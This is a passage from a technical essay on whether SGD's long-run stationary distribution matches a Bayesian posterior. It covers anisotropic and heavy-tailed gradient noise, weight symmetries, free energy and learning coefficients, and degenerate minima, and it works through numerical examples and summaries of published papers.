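Lowering the learning rate η increases the worse well's advantage here. A tenfold cut in η cuts both noise strengths tenfold, so the exponents become 40 and 60, and the worse well holds about 8 × 10⁸ times the mass of the best one. With uniform noise, the same cut would have raised the best well's advantage from a factor of 5 to about 9 million. Lower noise increases the advantage of whichever well the exponents already favor. In this example, they favor the worse well whenever its noise is less than 60% of the noise in the best well.

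### The general result for SGD

*What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of calculation to many dimensions and many minima. It analyzes the discrete steps of SGD rather than the continuous-time approximation.

They start by giving every path through weight space a cost, which measures how improbable the noise must be for SGD to follow that path. Rolling downhill along the gradient costs nothing. With Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every direction, the cost is the squared deviation from the downhill velocity, added up along the path and divided by 2σ². Next they consider the critical regions, the connected sets of points where the gradient of the loss is zero. The cost of a transition between two of these is the cost of the cheapest path. Finally, each region gets an energy, the smallest total cost of a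 set of transitions that leads to it from every other region. The stationary probability near region i is then proportional to

exp(−Eᵢ/η),

up to errors in the exponent that become negligible as η shrinks.

In the two-well example, any set of transitions that leads to the best well must include the climb out of the worse one, so E/η is 6 for the best well. It is 4 for the worse well and 10 for the hilltop, which requires the climbs out of both wells. The difference of 2 between the wells gives the factor e². The theorem is too coarse to capture the remaining factor of 1.58. It would also miss most effects of a well's volume, which can matter a lot when there are millions of weights.

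For small enough η, nearly all the probability lies near the region of lowest energy. Saddle points and local maxima each have exponentially less probability than some minimum. With Gaussian noise of constant variance, the energy is 2L/σ² plus a constant, so the lowest-energy region is also the global minimum of the loss. If the noise varies across parameter space, the lowest-energy region can differ from the global minimum of the loss.

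Azizian and colleagues analyze the case where the noise covariance near a minimum is proportional to the loss times a fixed curvature matrix. They base this form on experiments by Mori and colleagues, who found that noise variance in deep networks grows in proportion to the loss. Under this noise, the depth of a minimum affects its energy only through a logarithm, while its curvature has a direct effect, so a flat minimum can have the lowest energy even when another minimum is deeper. They also prove that a minimum of any depth has the lowest energy if the noise around it is weak enough compared with the noise elsewhere.

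These theorems cover a broad class of losses, but they rest on several assumptions. The loss must grow without bound far from the origin, and it must have a smooth enough gradient and finitely many critical regions. Far from the origin, the gradient must also be large compared with the noise. Extreme noise must be no more common than under a Gaussian, and there must be some noise in every direction at every point. Finally, η must be small enough, but there is no practical guide to how small. The paper's example is the Himmelblau function, a standard test function of two variables. After 20,000 steps at η = 0.01, the distribution of 1,000 runs resembled the prediction. However, all four minima have a loss of exactly zero, so the example doesn't test how the depth of a minimum affects how often SGD ends up there.

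The hardest requirement for neural networks to meet is noise in every direction. Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025) point out in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* that a network with more weights than examples always has directions without noise.

### Weights that circulate

In one dimension, the downhill flow and the noise flow must cancel at every point for the distribution to be stationary. In two or more dimensions, they don't have to cancel completely, because the remaining flow can run in closed loops that keep the weights circulating without changing the distribution. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) built a theory of SGD around this possibility in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*.

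They define a potential Φ as minus the logarithm of the stationary density, multiplied by a temperature proportional to η/B. They then prove that SGD minimises the average of Φ minus an entropy term. Variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior, minimises the same kind of objective. Φ differs from the training loss unless the noise is isotropic, so SGD usually performs variational inference on a different loss from the one chosen for training. The proof assumes that a stationary distribution exists and that the force left over after accounting for Φ has zero divergence, so that it moves probability around without concentrating it anywhere.

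A quadratic bowl shows the effect on a small scale. Suppose that the loss is ½(w₁² + 3w₂²), and that the noise is equally strong in the two directions but has a correlation of 0.5 between them. Solving the equation for the spread from the previous section gives

Φ ≈ ½(1.23w₁² − 1.85w₁w₂ + 3.69w₂²).

The contours of the distribution are tilted relative to those of the loss. The iterates also tend to circle the minimum, about once every 13/η steps. At η = 0.01 that is about 1,300 steps, whereas a displacement along w₁ fades in about 100, so noise would largely hide the rotation in a single run. The rotation occurs because the noise and the curvature have different axes. In the well-specified case, C = H, they share axes and there is no rotation.

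Chaudhari and Soatto also measured the covariance matrix of the minibatch gradients in small networks. Its rank was between 0.3% and 2% of its dimension, which is strong evidence that the noise was very far from isotropic. Their Fourier analysis of the weights' trajectories late in training showed slow components that Brownian motion around a minimum should not have.

The evidence for loops is weaker, because a steady drift along a flat valley would also produce slow components, and a run that has not equilibrated may well be drifting.

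### Symmetry and a distribution on a thin subset

In many networks, scaling one weight up and another down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. If a network multiplies its input by w and then by u, doubling u and halving w has no effect. Networks with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero, have this symmetry at every hidden unit.

Minibatch noise treats such pairs in a peculiar way. Let g be the minibatch gradient of the loss with respect to the product uw. One SGD step changes u to u − ηwg and w to w − ηug. Squaring both and subtracting gives

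new (u² − w²) = old (u² − w²) × (1 − η²g²).

The first-order terms in η cancel, so the noise never pushes the imbalance u² − w² at random. If the learning rate is small enough, the noise only shrinks the imbalance. With η = 0.1 and g² about 1, the imbalance halves every 69 steps. In the long run |u| = |w|, so the weights lie on a pair of lines in the plane. Langevin noise instead makes the weights diffuse along the direction that the symmetry leaves free.

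Ziyin and colleagues call the general version of this result the law of balance. They use it to find the exact stationary distribution of SGD, in the continuous-time approximation, for a simplified linear network of any depth and width. That distribution lies on a thin subset of weight space that has zero probability under a posterior with a smooth density, so the KL divergence between the two is infinite in both directions. Mandt and colleagues' method of choosing the learning rate that minimises this divergence cannot work here, because the divergence is infinite at every learning rate.

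The solution has other features that a Gibbs distribution lacks. In a two-layer version with positively correlated inputs x and labels y, the stationary distribution collapses onto zero weights if η/B exceeds E[xy]/Var[xy], and the network learns nothing. When x is standard normal and y equals x plus noise of variance 1, the threshold is 1/3. Raising the noise variance to 9 lowers it to 1/11. Near the threshold, a larger learning rate makes the weights fluctuate less. The stationary distribution is also not unique, because weights that start at exactly zero stay there.

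These results are proved only for a toy model, as the paper states. In an experiment on a two-layer ReLU network with synthetic data, the gradient noise in the two layers became balanced, but their norms balanced only approximately. With many weights on each side of a unit, the point of balance depends on the current weights and can move. The experiment therefore supports the pull toward balance in real networks, but not an infinite divergence from the posterior.

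### Noise that vanishes at zero training loss

A network interpolates its training data when it fits every example perfectly and each example's loss is at its own minimum. Every per-example gradient is then zero, so every minibatch gradient is also zero and SGD stops.

The one-dimensional formula shows what happens near such a point. Setting D₀ = 0 in the regression example gives

p(w) ∝ |w|^(−2 − h/D₂),

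which has an infinite integral around w = 0. No such density can exist, and all the probability collapses onto the minimum itself. If several minima fit the data perfectly, each is an absorbing set, so the stationary distribution is not unique. Azizian and colleagues cite a related theorem by Wojtowytsch for the continuous-time version of SGD. If the global minima form a smooth surface on which the noise vanishes, the stationary distribution concentrates on that surface.

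Barbieri and colleagues prove that, under conditions on how the loss grows and how the noise varies, SGD's continuous-time equation has at least one stationary distribution even when the noise is missing in some directions. There may be more than one, and they may not have densities. In one of their examples, the loss is a quadratic bowl with noise along only one axis, and the distribution collapses onto that axis. Adding a little Gaussian noise at every step makes the stationary distribution unique, but their bound on the distance from it grows without limit as the added noise goes to zero. They know of no proof that SGD converges to a stationary distribution when the noise is degenerate and the loss is not quadratic.

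Exact absorption is an idealisation for most networks. Cross-entropy loss is above zero at any finite weights, so the minibatch noise can become very small but doesn't vanish. Noisy labels and weight decay also keep the per-example gradients from all reaching zero together. Very weak noise can still have nearly the same effect as absorption over a training run.

### Convergence to a local maximum

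When −D₂ < h < 0, w = 0 is a local maximum, yet the formula for vanishing noise still has an infinite integral around it. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2022) construct examples in which SGD converges to a local maximum in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*.

In their warm-up example, the loss on one data point is xw²/2. In one version, x is 1 or −2 with equal probability, so the average loss is −w²/4, which has a maximum at w = 0. At η = 1, an SGD step sets w to zero when x = 1 and triples it when x = −2. After 20 steps, about one run in a million still has a nonzero w, which is 3.5 billion times its starting value. The average of w over all runs grows by 50% at every step, just as w does under full-batch gradient descent, yet almost every run ends at the maximum.

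The result does not depend on hitting zero exactly. For this distribution of x, SGD converges to the maximum at any learning rate between 0.5 and about 1.28 and escapes at lower rates. In simulation, 2,000 runs at η = 0.8 behaved as predicted. Adding a term w⁴/4 creates two proper minima, but no run converged to either, although many started close to one.

*SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* also includes an example with a tiny neural network, which has one hidden unit and two weights and is trained on a single input whose label is randomly −1 or 2. At η = 0.001, the runs reached the minimum, where the loss is 2.25. At η = 0.1, all 1,000 runs ended at a saddle point with a loss of 2.5, and above 0.108 training diverged. In a similar test, AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, converged to a local maximum. Adam with momentum did not converge to the maximum, but it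 also stayed away from the minimum.

In another constructed loss, SGD converges to the sharper of two kinds of minima because the noise vanishes there. This is sometimes a useful counterexample to the idea that SGD is always biased toward flat minima, but the sharper minima here are also deeper, so a cold Gibbs distribution would concentrate on them too.

These results do not contradict the theorem that minima dominate saddle points, because the theorem requires noise everywhere and a small learning rate. The paper describes its examples as toy constructions far from practice. It cites the negative curvature that others have measured in large trained networks as indirect evidence that something similar may happen there. But a network that has not finished leaving a saddle would also show negative curvature.

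### Heavy-tailed noise

The analysis so far assumes that extreme gradients are rare. Several groups have reported that gradient noise in deep learning is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a noise value larger than z falls only as a power of z, z^(−α). Such noise changes how SGD leaves a minimum and how it divides its time between minima.

With Gaussian noise, the weights escape a well through a long run of steps that happen to push them outward, and the expected wait grows exponentially as η falls. With heavy-tailed noise, one very large step is enough. A single step crosses a distance r if the noise exceeds r/η, which happens with probability proportional to (η/r)^α, so the expected wait grows only as (r/η)^α. The wait depends on the width of the well and hardly at all on the height of the barrier. If one of two wells is twice as wide as the other and α = 1.5, SGD stays about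 2.8 times as long in the wider one. That ratio stays the same as η falls, whereas a Gibbs distribution would concentrate in the deeper well.

Gradient clipping, a common safeguard that caps the length of each step, changes the result again. Wang and Rhee (2025), in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, prove that a well which takes J capped steps to leave holds SGD for a time that grows roughly as

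1/η^(J(α − 1) + 1).

With α = 1.5 and η = 0.01, leaving a well takes about 1,000 steps for J = 1 and 10,000 for J = 2, ignoring constant factors. With η = 0.0001, it takes about 1 million and 100 million steps. As η goes to zero, SGD spends almost all its time in the wells that take the most steps to leave, even if their loss is higher.

Simulations on a one-dimensional loss with four minima agreed with the theorem. In tests on deep networks, Wang and Rhee injected heavy-tailed noise and then clipped the gradients, and the networks reached flatter minima and generalised better than with standard SGD. Because these tests used a modified algorithm, they do not show whether ordinary minibatch noise has tails heavy enough to do the same. On a finite dataset, the largest per-example gradient at a given w limits the noise there, so the noise can follow a power law only up to some cutoff.

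Wang and Rhee also argue that Gaussian noise can't explain how SGD finds flat minima in a reasonable time, because it would take astronomically long to move SGD between minima. This argument works only if SGD reaches flat minima by leaving sharp ones. SGD might instead reach them during its initial descent, without first settling in another minimum.

### Where a posterior may still be a good approximation

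People who use SGD for Bayesian inference can reply that, like Mandt and colleagues, they only wanted to approximate the posterior around one optimum. The local calculation still holds if the noise changes little over the region the weights explore, even if it changes a lot elsewhere.

Another reply is that only the network's function matters. In the example with u and w, the collapse onto |u| = |w| doesn't affect the predictions, which depend on the product v = uw. In the two-layer case where y equals x plus noise of variance 1 and η/B = 0.01, the stationary distribution of v peaks at about 0.97, close to the best value of 1, and has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Apart from the small bias in the peak, it resembles a tempered posterior for v at T = 0.02n. So SGD can approximate the tempered posterior reasonably well in function space even though the divergence in weight space is infinite,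 at least at small learning rates. Ziyin and colleagues suggest removing the symmetries from the loss before using SGD for Bayesian inference.

Neither reply works for the two wells. Inside each well, SGD samples a local tempered posterior, at T = 0.25n in the best well and T = 0.1n in the worse one. But with a flat prior and equal curvatures, a tempered posterior puts more mass in the lower-loss well at every temperature, so none can put 12 times as much mass in the worse well. A prior chosen to match that ratio at one learning rate would fail to match it at another. Function space does not help either, because two networks whose training losses differ by 0.4 do not compute the same function.

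## Why the stationary distribution can leave out the best parameter

If minibatch noise were isotropic and constant, SGD would sample an exact Gibbs distribution, whose density is highest at the global minimum of the training loss. SGD could still spend almost no time near that minimum, because the probability of a region is its density times its volume, and a network with many weights can have vastly more volume at a slightly higher loss.

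"Best parameter" can mean the one with the lowest training loss, which an optimiser is designed to find. It can also mean the one with the lowest expected loss on new data, which matters more to someone who wants to use the network. The two can differ because some of the fit to the training set is due to chance.

The collection of networks that predicts best when averaged may not include the best single network. For example, one network might give the correct label a probability of 0.9 on half of all inputs and 0.1 on the rest, while a second does the reverse. Each has an average loss of 1.20. A third network that always gives the correct label 0.45 has a loss of 0.80, so it is the best of the three. But averaging the predictions of the first two gives the correct label 0.5 on every input, for a loss of 0.69.

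### Loss against volume

The free energy of a phase A is minus the logarithm of its unnormalised probability:

F(A) = −log ∫_A p(w) exp(−nL(w)/T) dw.

A phase with a free energy 10 lower than another's is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable. When the loss L is constant across a phase with prior volume V, the free energy is F = nL/T − log V. A phase can therefore have a low free energy because its loss is low or because its prior volume is large.

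The loss usually varies within a phase. With a flat prior, the free energy is then

F(A) = (average of nL)/T − S,

where the average is over samples from the phase and S is their entropy, a measure of the logarithm of the volume over which they spread. Physicists multiply this by T and write it as U − TS, energy minus temperature times entropy. Among all distributions on the phase, the Gibbs distribution gives this expression its smallest value.

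### Two wells in 100 dimensions

Take a loss with two quadratic wells in 100 dimensions, a flat prior and n = 10,000. One well is half as wide as the other in every direction, so its volume at a given height above its bottom is 2¹⁰⁰ times smaller. It is also deeper, by 100 ln 2 = 69.3 in nL, or 0.0069 in average loss per example. The narrow well's mass relative to the broad well's is

2⁻¹⁰⁰ × exp(69.3/T) = 2^(100(1/T − 1)).

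| Temperature | Mass of the narrow well relative to the broad one |
|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰ |
| T = 0.9 | 2,200 |
| T = 1 | 1 |
| T = 1.1 | 0.002 |
| T = 2 | 2⁻⁵⁰, about 10⁻¹⁵ |

At T = 1 the narrow well's extra depth exactly offsets its smaller volume, so the two wells are equally probable. At T = 2 even a perfect sampler almost never visits the narrow well, although that well contains the global minimum. Both wells hold more than 1% of the probability only between T = 0.94 and T = 1.07. With a million dimensions and the same widths and depth per dimension, that range would be 10,000 times narrower.

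Under isotropic noise, the temperature is proportional to the learning rate. Raising the learning rate by 10% could therefore reduce the narrow well's share of the probability from half to 0.2%, if SGD had unlimited time to move between the wells.

The size of the dataset matters less for SGD than for the posterior. At T = 1, doubling n doubles the gap in nL and puts the narrow well ahead by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. But SGD's own temperature is T = nησ²/(2B), so the ratio that multiplies the loss is

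n/T = 2B/(ησ²),

which doesn't contain n. At a fixed learning rate and batch size, more data leave the balance between the wells alone unless they change the loss or the gradient noise. To follow the posterior, one would have to lower η/B in proportion to 1/n.

### The loss of a typical draw

Even a single well almost excludes its own minimum. In a quadratic well, each direction adds T/2 to nL on average, whatever its curvature, because the samples spread farther where the loss is flatter. A draw in d dimensions therefore sits

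dT/(2n)

above the minimum in average loss. In the example at T = 1 this is 0.005, or 50 in nL, with a standard deviation of about 7. The chance that a draw lands within 1 of the bottom in nL is about 10⁻⁶⁵. The density is highest at the bottom, but there is hardly any volume there.

For a network with a million weights, 50,000 training examples and T = 1, the same formula gives an excess loss of 10 nats per example. Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3 nats, so the posterior would consist of networks that do far worse than guessing.

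The quadratic approximation must be wrong here. Multiplying the prior by exp(−nL/T) can only shift probability toward lower loss, so the average training loss under a tempered posterior cannot exceed the average under the prior. If networks drawn from the prior do about as well as guessing, the posterior average cannot be 10 nats.

The calculation is wrong in two ways. It uses the quadratic approximation at losses far above the range where it holds, and it adds T/2 for every direction, including those in which the weights can move a long way without affecting the loss. With a Gaussian prior of inverse variance α, a direction of curvature h adds only T/2 × nh/(nh + αT), which is close to zero when nh is much smaller than αT. If draws had an excess loss of 0.01 nats instead of 10, the network would behave as if the data constrained 1,000 of its million weights.

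### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory replaces the count of weights with the learning coefficient λ. As ε shrinks, the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. For an ordinary quadratic minimum with d weights, this region is an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε, so λ = d/2. For the loss w⁴ in one dimension, the region has width proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. A lower λ means more volume remains at very low loss.

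When V(ε) follows this power law, the typical excess loss is λT/n, and integrating over all the levels of loss gives

F ≈ nL₀/T + λ log(n/T),

where L₀ is the loss at the best parameter in the phase. At T = 1 these are the leading terms of the expansion that Sumio Watanabe, the founder of singular learning theory, proved for a broad class of models as n goes to infinity. The formula that Smith and Le use for the evidence of a basin has the same form with λ = d/2.

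The first term grows in proportion to n, and the second only in proportion to log n. A phase with a higher loss and a lower λ can therefore dominate at small n but not at large n. For example, an accurate phase might have L₀ = 0.10 and λ = 100, and a simple phase L₀ = 0.11 and λ = 50. If we ignore the smaller terms, the accurate phase's free energy minus the simple phase's at T = 1 is 50 log n − 0.01n.

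| Training examples | Lead of the simple phase |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 335 |
| 5,000 | 376 |
| 20,000 | 295 |
| 50,000 | 41 |
| 100,000 | −424 |

The simple phase keeps essentially all the posterior probability until n is about 54,500. The accurate phase then takes over within a few hundred more examples.

### Does the expansion apply to real networks?

Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that networks of realistic size are far from the limit in which Watanabe's expansion is accurate. He accepts the theorem but objects that it keeps the number of parameters fixed while the number of examples, n, goes to infinity, whereas real networks have a great many parameters, and the n needed to guarantee the result may be exponential in some power of the parameter count.

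The expansion misses the difference in volume between the two wells. Both are quadratic in 100 dimensions, so both have λ = 50 and the same volume term. Their volumes differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, which affects only the constant that the expansion leaves out. The wells' constants differ by 100 ln 2 ≈ 69. This difference doesn't grow with n, but it does grow with the number of weights.

Vaintrob also objects that λ depends on exact features of the loss that a small perturbation destroys. The loss w⁴ has λ = 1/4, but w⁴ + 0.001w² has λ = 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero. The posterior concentrates that close to zero only when n is well above a million. At n = 10,000, its samples behave almost as if the quadratic term were absent. If a network only approximately implements a clean mathematical solution, its true λ could likewise be a poor guide to its behaviour at any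 realistic n.

He concedes that worst-case bounds like these are often too pessimistic, so he gives two cases where he thinks the expansion actually fails. One is modular addition with squared-error loss, for which a theory of wide networks matches experiments. In that theory, the leading term of the free energy comes from each hidden neuron drawing its input weights independently from a fixed distribution. That term's coefficient is a numerical integral over the distribution, whereas singular learning theory predicts a rational number from the geometry of a singular point.

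The other case is approximating a weight matrix by a product of two smaller matrices. The free energy then depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions. The expansion works if some of these values are exactly zero and n is much larger than the inverse square of the smallest nonzero one. In trained networks, however, the i-th singular value falls roughly as i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.4, the 500th and 501st values differ by less than 0.1%, so there is no natural cutoff below which to treat the values as zero. According to Vaintrob, the expansion then fails to predict even how the free energy scales with n. He leaves out most of the mathematics behind this claim, so it is less certain than the general point about exact zeros.

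Researchers who use learning coefficients can reply that they usually measure them instead of deriving them from the expansion. The usual estimate is

λ̂ = (n/T) × (average loss of samples near w* − L(w*)),

where w* is the trained network. For any loss function, λ̂ is the rate at which nL(w*)/T, the cost of fit, and the local free energy pull apart as log(n/T) increases. So it describes the volume around the network at the n and T of the measurement, whether or not V(ε) follows a power law. Vaintrob agrees that such measurements are useful, and cites his own work with Nina Panickssery, in which λ̂ tracked the description length of the algorithms that networks learned for modular addition. He would call this thermodynamics rather than singular learning theory.

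This reply seems right, but it greatly limits the use of λ̂. Without the expansion, a value of λ̂ at one n does not predict which phase will dominate at another. The single value measured at the end of training is then not enough to compare two phases. The comparison requires their free energies, which one can get by adding up λ̂ over a range of temperatures and also measuring the volume of each phase at the highest temperature.

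### The least complexity for a given error

The same trade-off appears in a discrete form in *The generalization phase diagram*, where Vaintrob plots the complexity of the simplest program that solves a task to within each level of error. His toy task is to recognise ten-letter strings that begin with certain prefixes. The alphabet has 100 letters, and the list contains one prefix of one letter, 100 of two letters, 10,000 of three letters and so on, with no overlaps. Each length accounts for 1% of all strings.

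A program that always answers "no" is wrong on 10% of strings. Memorising the single letter lowers the error to 9%, and memorising the 100 two-letter prefixes as well lowers it to 8%. Reaching 7% takes another 10,000 prefixes, so each percentage point requires 100 times as many as the one before.

A tempered posterior also penalizes complexity if simpler solutions take up more volume. Suppose that each wrong answer adds 1 nat of loss and that encoding a k-letter prefix reduces log volume by log(100^k) = 4.6k nats. With a million training strings, a two-letter prefix occurs about 100 times, so encoding it gains 100/T nats from lower loss and loses 9.2 nats of log volume. The posterior includes it at T = 1 but not at T = 20. A three-letter prefix occurs about once and reduces log volume by 13.8 nats, so the posterior leaves it out even at T = 1. The program that makes no errors exists at every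 temperature, but at these two its lower loss would not make up for its smaller volume.

Limited data also change the diagram. With D training examples, a program can always memorise one example and gain 1/D in training accuracy. Once a prefix covers fewer than 1/D of all strings, learning it is no better than memorising a single example. Vaintrob calls this the "infrared catastrophe", in which the steps for all longer prefixes merge into one stretch of memorisation. With 100,000 examples and an alphabet of 100 letters, only the first two steps remain separate.

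### Wide minima and test error

Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, use the competition between loss and volume to explain why SGD generalises well without finding the global minimum. For a minimum with curvatures h₁, …, h_d, they define the entropy per weight as

s = −(1/2d) × Σᵢ log hᵢ.

Without the prior, their free energy per example is L − (d/n)s. The ratio of weights to examples, d/n, acts as the temperature, so wide minima matter more when data are scarce. In the running example, d/n is 0.01 and the wells differ by ln 2 in s, so the formula gives the tie at T = 1.

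They tested part of this by training a network with 1,320 weights on 500 photographs of airplanes and cars, shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels, in 50 runs from different starting points. All the runs fitted the training images perfectly, and those that ended at higher entropy tended to have lower error on 2,000 new images. SGD also reached higher entropy on average than gradient descent without noise or with uncorrelated Gaussian noise. However, the printed formula for the uncorrelated noise lacks a factor of the learning rate, 0.1. If their code had the same omission, that noise was ten times too strong for a fair comparison.

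The training error was zero in every run, so the experiment links entropy to test error but doesn't test whether extra entropy can make up for a worse fit. The entropies are also rough, because about 10% of the measured curvatures were negative and Zhang and colleagues dropped every curvature smaller than the magnitude of the most negative one.

A more basic problem is that curvature depends on how the network is parameterised. Zhang and colleagues claim that their entropy does not depend on this, but doubling the units of a weight changes its curvature fourfold. Only the total probability of a well stays the same, because the prior density changes to compensate. Their own analysis of linear networks includes an example based on the rescaling symmetry described earlier. If two successive weights have a product of 1, the curvature at the minimum is 2 when both are 1 and about 100 when they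 are 10 and 0.1. They explain that entropy still correlates with test error in linear networks because standard initialisation gives the layers similar norms and training preserves this. Among balanced solutions, those with higher entropy have smaller weights, which generalise better in this setting. When they started from unbalanced layers, test error became less correlated with entropy but remained as strongly correlated with the size of the weights.

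### Measuring loss and entropy during SGD

In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) tested whether SGD at a fixed learning rate settles at the minimum of U − TS, where U is the average training loss and S is the entropy of the weights. They trained convolutional networks and ResNet-18s, a standard image classifier, on the small images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each architecture and dataset, they used a small network that could not fit all the training data and a large one that could. They tried 28 learning rates between 0.00001 and 1 with minibatches of 128. The convolutional networks trained for 1.6 million steps.

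Normalisation layers can change the effective learning rate during training even when the nominal rate is constant. To prevent this, the researchers used networks whose output depends only on the direction of the weight vector, and rescaled that vector to length 1 after every step. They estimated entropy from 1,000 weight vectors along a stretch of each run, by linking each vector to its 50 nearest neighbours and adding up the lengths of the links. An accurate estimate would need a number of samples exponential in the number of weights, so they assume only that their estimate rises and falls with the true entropy.

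In the small networks, higher learning rates gave both higher loss U and higher entropy S. For each learning rate, Sadrtdinov and colleagues looked for a temperature T at which that rate gave a lower U − TS than any other rate, which amounts to setting T = dU/dS. They found such a temperature across a wide range of rates, from 0.00018 to 0.01 for the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and it rose steadily with the learning rate. They excluded lower rates at which the run had not settled and higher rates at which the weights moved almost at random.

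The large networks behaved similarly at learning rates between about 0.001 and 0.005. At lower rates, their loss and entropy kept falling until the end of the run, and the temperature, now estimated from the changes in loss and entropy over time, decayed toward zero. This fits the earlier point that minibatch noise vanishes when a network fits every example perfectly. But the gradient measurements complicate this explanation. If the large network could reach zero loss on every example, the per-example gradients should eventually shrink in proportion to the full gradient. With all 50,000 training images, they shrank only as its 0.78th power, though the exponent approached 1 with fewer images.

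T is chosen to make the free energy lowest at the observed learning rate, so the real test is whether T rises with the learning rate. A sampler far from a Gibbs distribution can pass this test. In the earlier quadratic bowl, where C = H = diag(100, 1), the loss is proportional to η and the entropy grows as log η, so the fitted temperature is proportional to η, as the hypothesis requires. But at η = 0.01, n = 1000 and B = 10, SGD runs at temperatures of 50 and 0.5 in the two directions, while the fit gives their average, 25.25, which is far from both.

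The entropy estimates also come from short stretches of single runs. They measure how widely SGD spreads within the region it currently occupies, and don't cover wells the run never visited. So the experiments support a local trade-off between loss and spread, but they don't show that free energy determines which phase SGD ends up in.

In *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, the same group developed an analogy between SGD and an ideal gas. With isotropic noise, SGD on a sphere exactly minimises U − TS, where U is the training loss, T is temperature and S is entropy. In real networks, Chaudhari and Soatto's potential Φ replaces U. Because Φ is unknown, the group could not check the minimisation directly. They tested a predicted relation between entropy, learning rate and weight decay on a ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights, and it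 held to within about 3%.

That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the relation can hold without any free energy being at a minimum. It follows if the length of the weight vector scales as (η/γ)^(1/4), where γ is the weight decay, and the distribution of the vector's direction depends only on ηγ.

### When it matters that the best parameter is missing

Leaving out the best parameter often does no harm. In the two-well example, the narrow well's loss is lower by 0.0069 per example on 10,000 training examples. If the difference between the two networks' losses has a standard deviation of 0.5 across examples, that gap is only 1.4 standard errors, so the broad well could easily do as well or better on new data.

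At T = 1 there is also a principled reason to prefer the phase with the lower free energy. Suppose we predict the training examples one at a time, each from the posterior given the earlier examples, restricted to one phase. The phase's free energy equals the total loss of these predictions minus the log of the phase's prior probability. The phase with the lower free energy therefore has the lower loss on examples not yet seen, after adjusting for the prior. At other temperatures this equality fails, and a sampler at T = 2 can exclude a phase that predicts such examples very well.

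A wide spread can be useful when several networks are averaged. The ideal-gas paper notes that averaging the weights of networks from a single run works best when the networks are both accurate and different from one another, and cites evidence that the best learning rates for this are often too high for the run to converge. The best temperature for averaged predictions has to be found by experiment, and experiments on cold posteriors have found that it is often below 1.

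Even at T = 1, the posterior can also favour a phase that used to predict better but no longer does. In the example with an accurate and a simple phase, the expected loss on the next data point, after averaging over the posterior within a phase, is about L₀ + λ/n. The accurate phase predicts better once n exceeds 5,000, and the simple phase's lead in posterior probability then begins to shrink. But the simple phase keeps nearly all the probability until n is about 54,500, because the posterior still counts the earlier data, which the simple phase predicted better. At n = 20,000, the expected loss is 0.105 for the accurate phase and 0.1125 for the simple one, yet the exact posterior favours the simple phase by a factor of e²⁹⁵.

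The resulting errors are also easy to miss when they affect only rare cases. Vaintrob compares a simple rule for regular French verbs, which covers many words, with the irregular forms, which must each be memorised. A sampler whose temperature is too high would learn the rule and skip most of the exceptions. Its average loss might be only slightly higher, but it would get those verbs wrong every time, and averaging over more samples from the same phase would not help.

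## Degenerate minima and whether SGD favours them

The local theory of SGD assumed a loss that curves upward in every direction around an isolated minimum. The minima of neural networks are usually degenerate, meaning the weights can move in some directions without changing the loss, at least to second order. These flat directions form lines and surfaces of minima that can cross. The posterior favours the crossings because low-loss volume is concentrated there. Whether SGD also favours them depends on how its noise behaves in flat directions.

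### Where two lines of minima cross

The loss L(a, b) = a²b² is zero wherever a = 0 or b = 0, so its minima are the two coordinate axes. At the point (a, 0) the curvature is 2a² across the axis and zero along it. The valley therefore widens toward the origin, where both curvatures are zero and a quadratic approximation is useless.

With a flat prior, the tempered posterior at a fixed a is a Gaussian in b with standard deviation √(T/2n)/|a|. The probability density at a along the valley is proportional to this width, so it grows as 1/|a| until very close to the crossing, where the other valley contributes most of the probability. The stretch from a = 0.01 to 0.1 therefore holds as much probability as the stretch from 0.1 to 1, which is ten times as long.

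The table shows what share of the low-loss area in the square |a|, |b| ≤ 1 lies in the central square |a|, |b| ≤ 0.1. For a single straight valley, L = b², that share would be 10% at every level.

| Loss below | Share in the central square |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 18% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 42% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 55% |
| 10⁻¹² | 69% |

The learning coefficient λ is 1/2 everywhere on the axes, including the crossing, but the multiplicity m is 2 at the crossing and 1 elsewhere. The volume with loss below ε shrinks as ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1), so the higher multiplicity adds only a logarithmic factor. For the posterior, the relevant ε is about T/n, and even with a million examples at T = 1, less than half the probability is near the crossing. A lower λ at the crossing would concentrate the posterior there much faster.

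The simplest model with this loss predicts abx for an input x, so all points on the axes make the same prediction. Ending at the crossing therefore has no practical benefit in this model. It matters in networks where solutions that make the same predictions on the training data differ on other inputs.

### Langevin dynamics along the valley

For a Langevin sampler, the difference in volume acts like a force. The sampler's b coordinate equilibrates across the valley while a hardly changes, and the resulting density along the valley, 1/|a|, equals exp(−log|a|). So log|a| plays the part of an energy. If one unit of time is n/(Tη) steps, then for large n/T the position a approximately follows

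da = −(1/a) dt + √2 dW.

The pull toward the crossing grows without bound as a approaches zero. In the limit of infinite n/T, the process reaches the crossing and stays there. Starting from a = 1, the probability that it has arrived by time t is exp(−1/(4t)), which is 78% at t = 1. However, with 50,000 examples, T = 1 and η = 0.01, one unit of time is five million steps.

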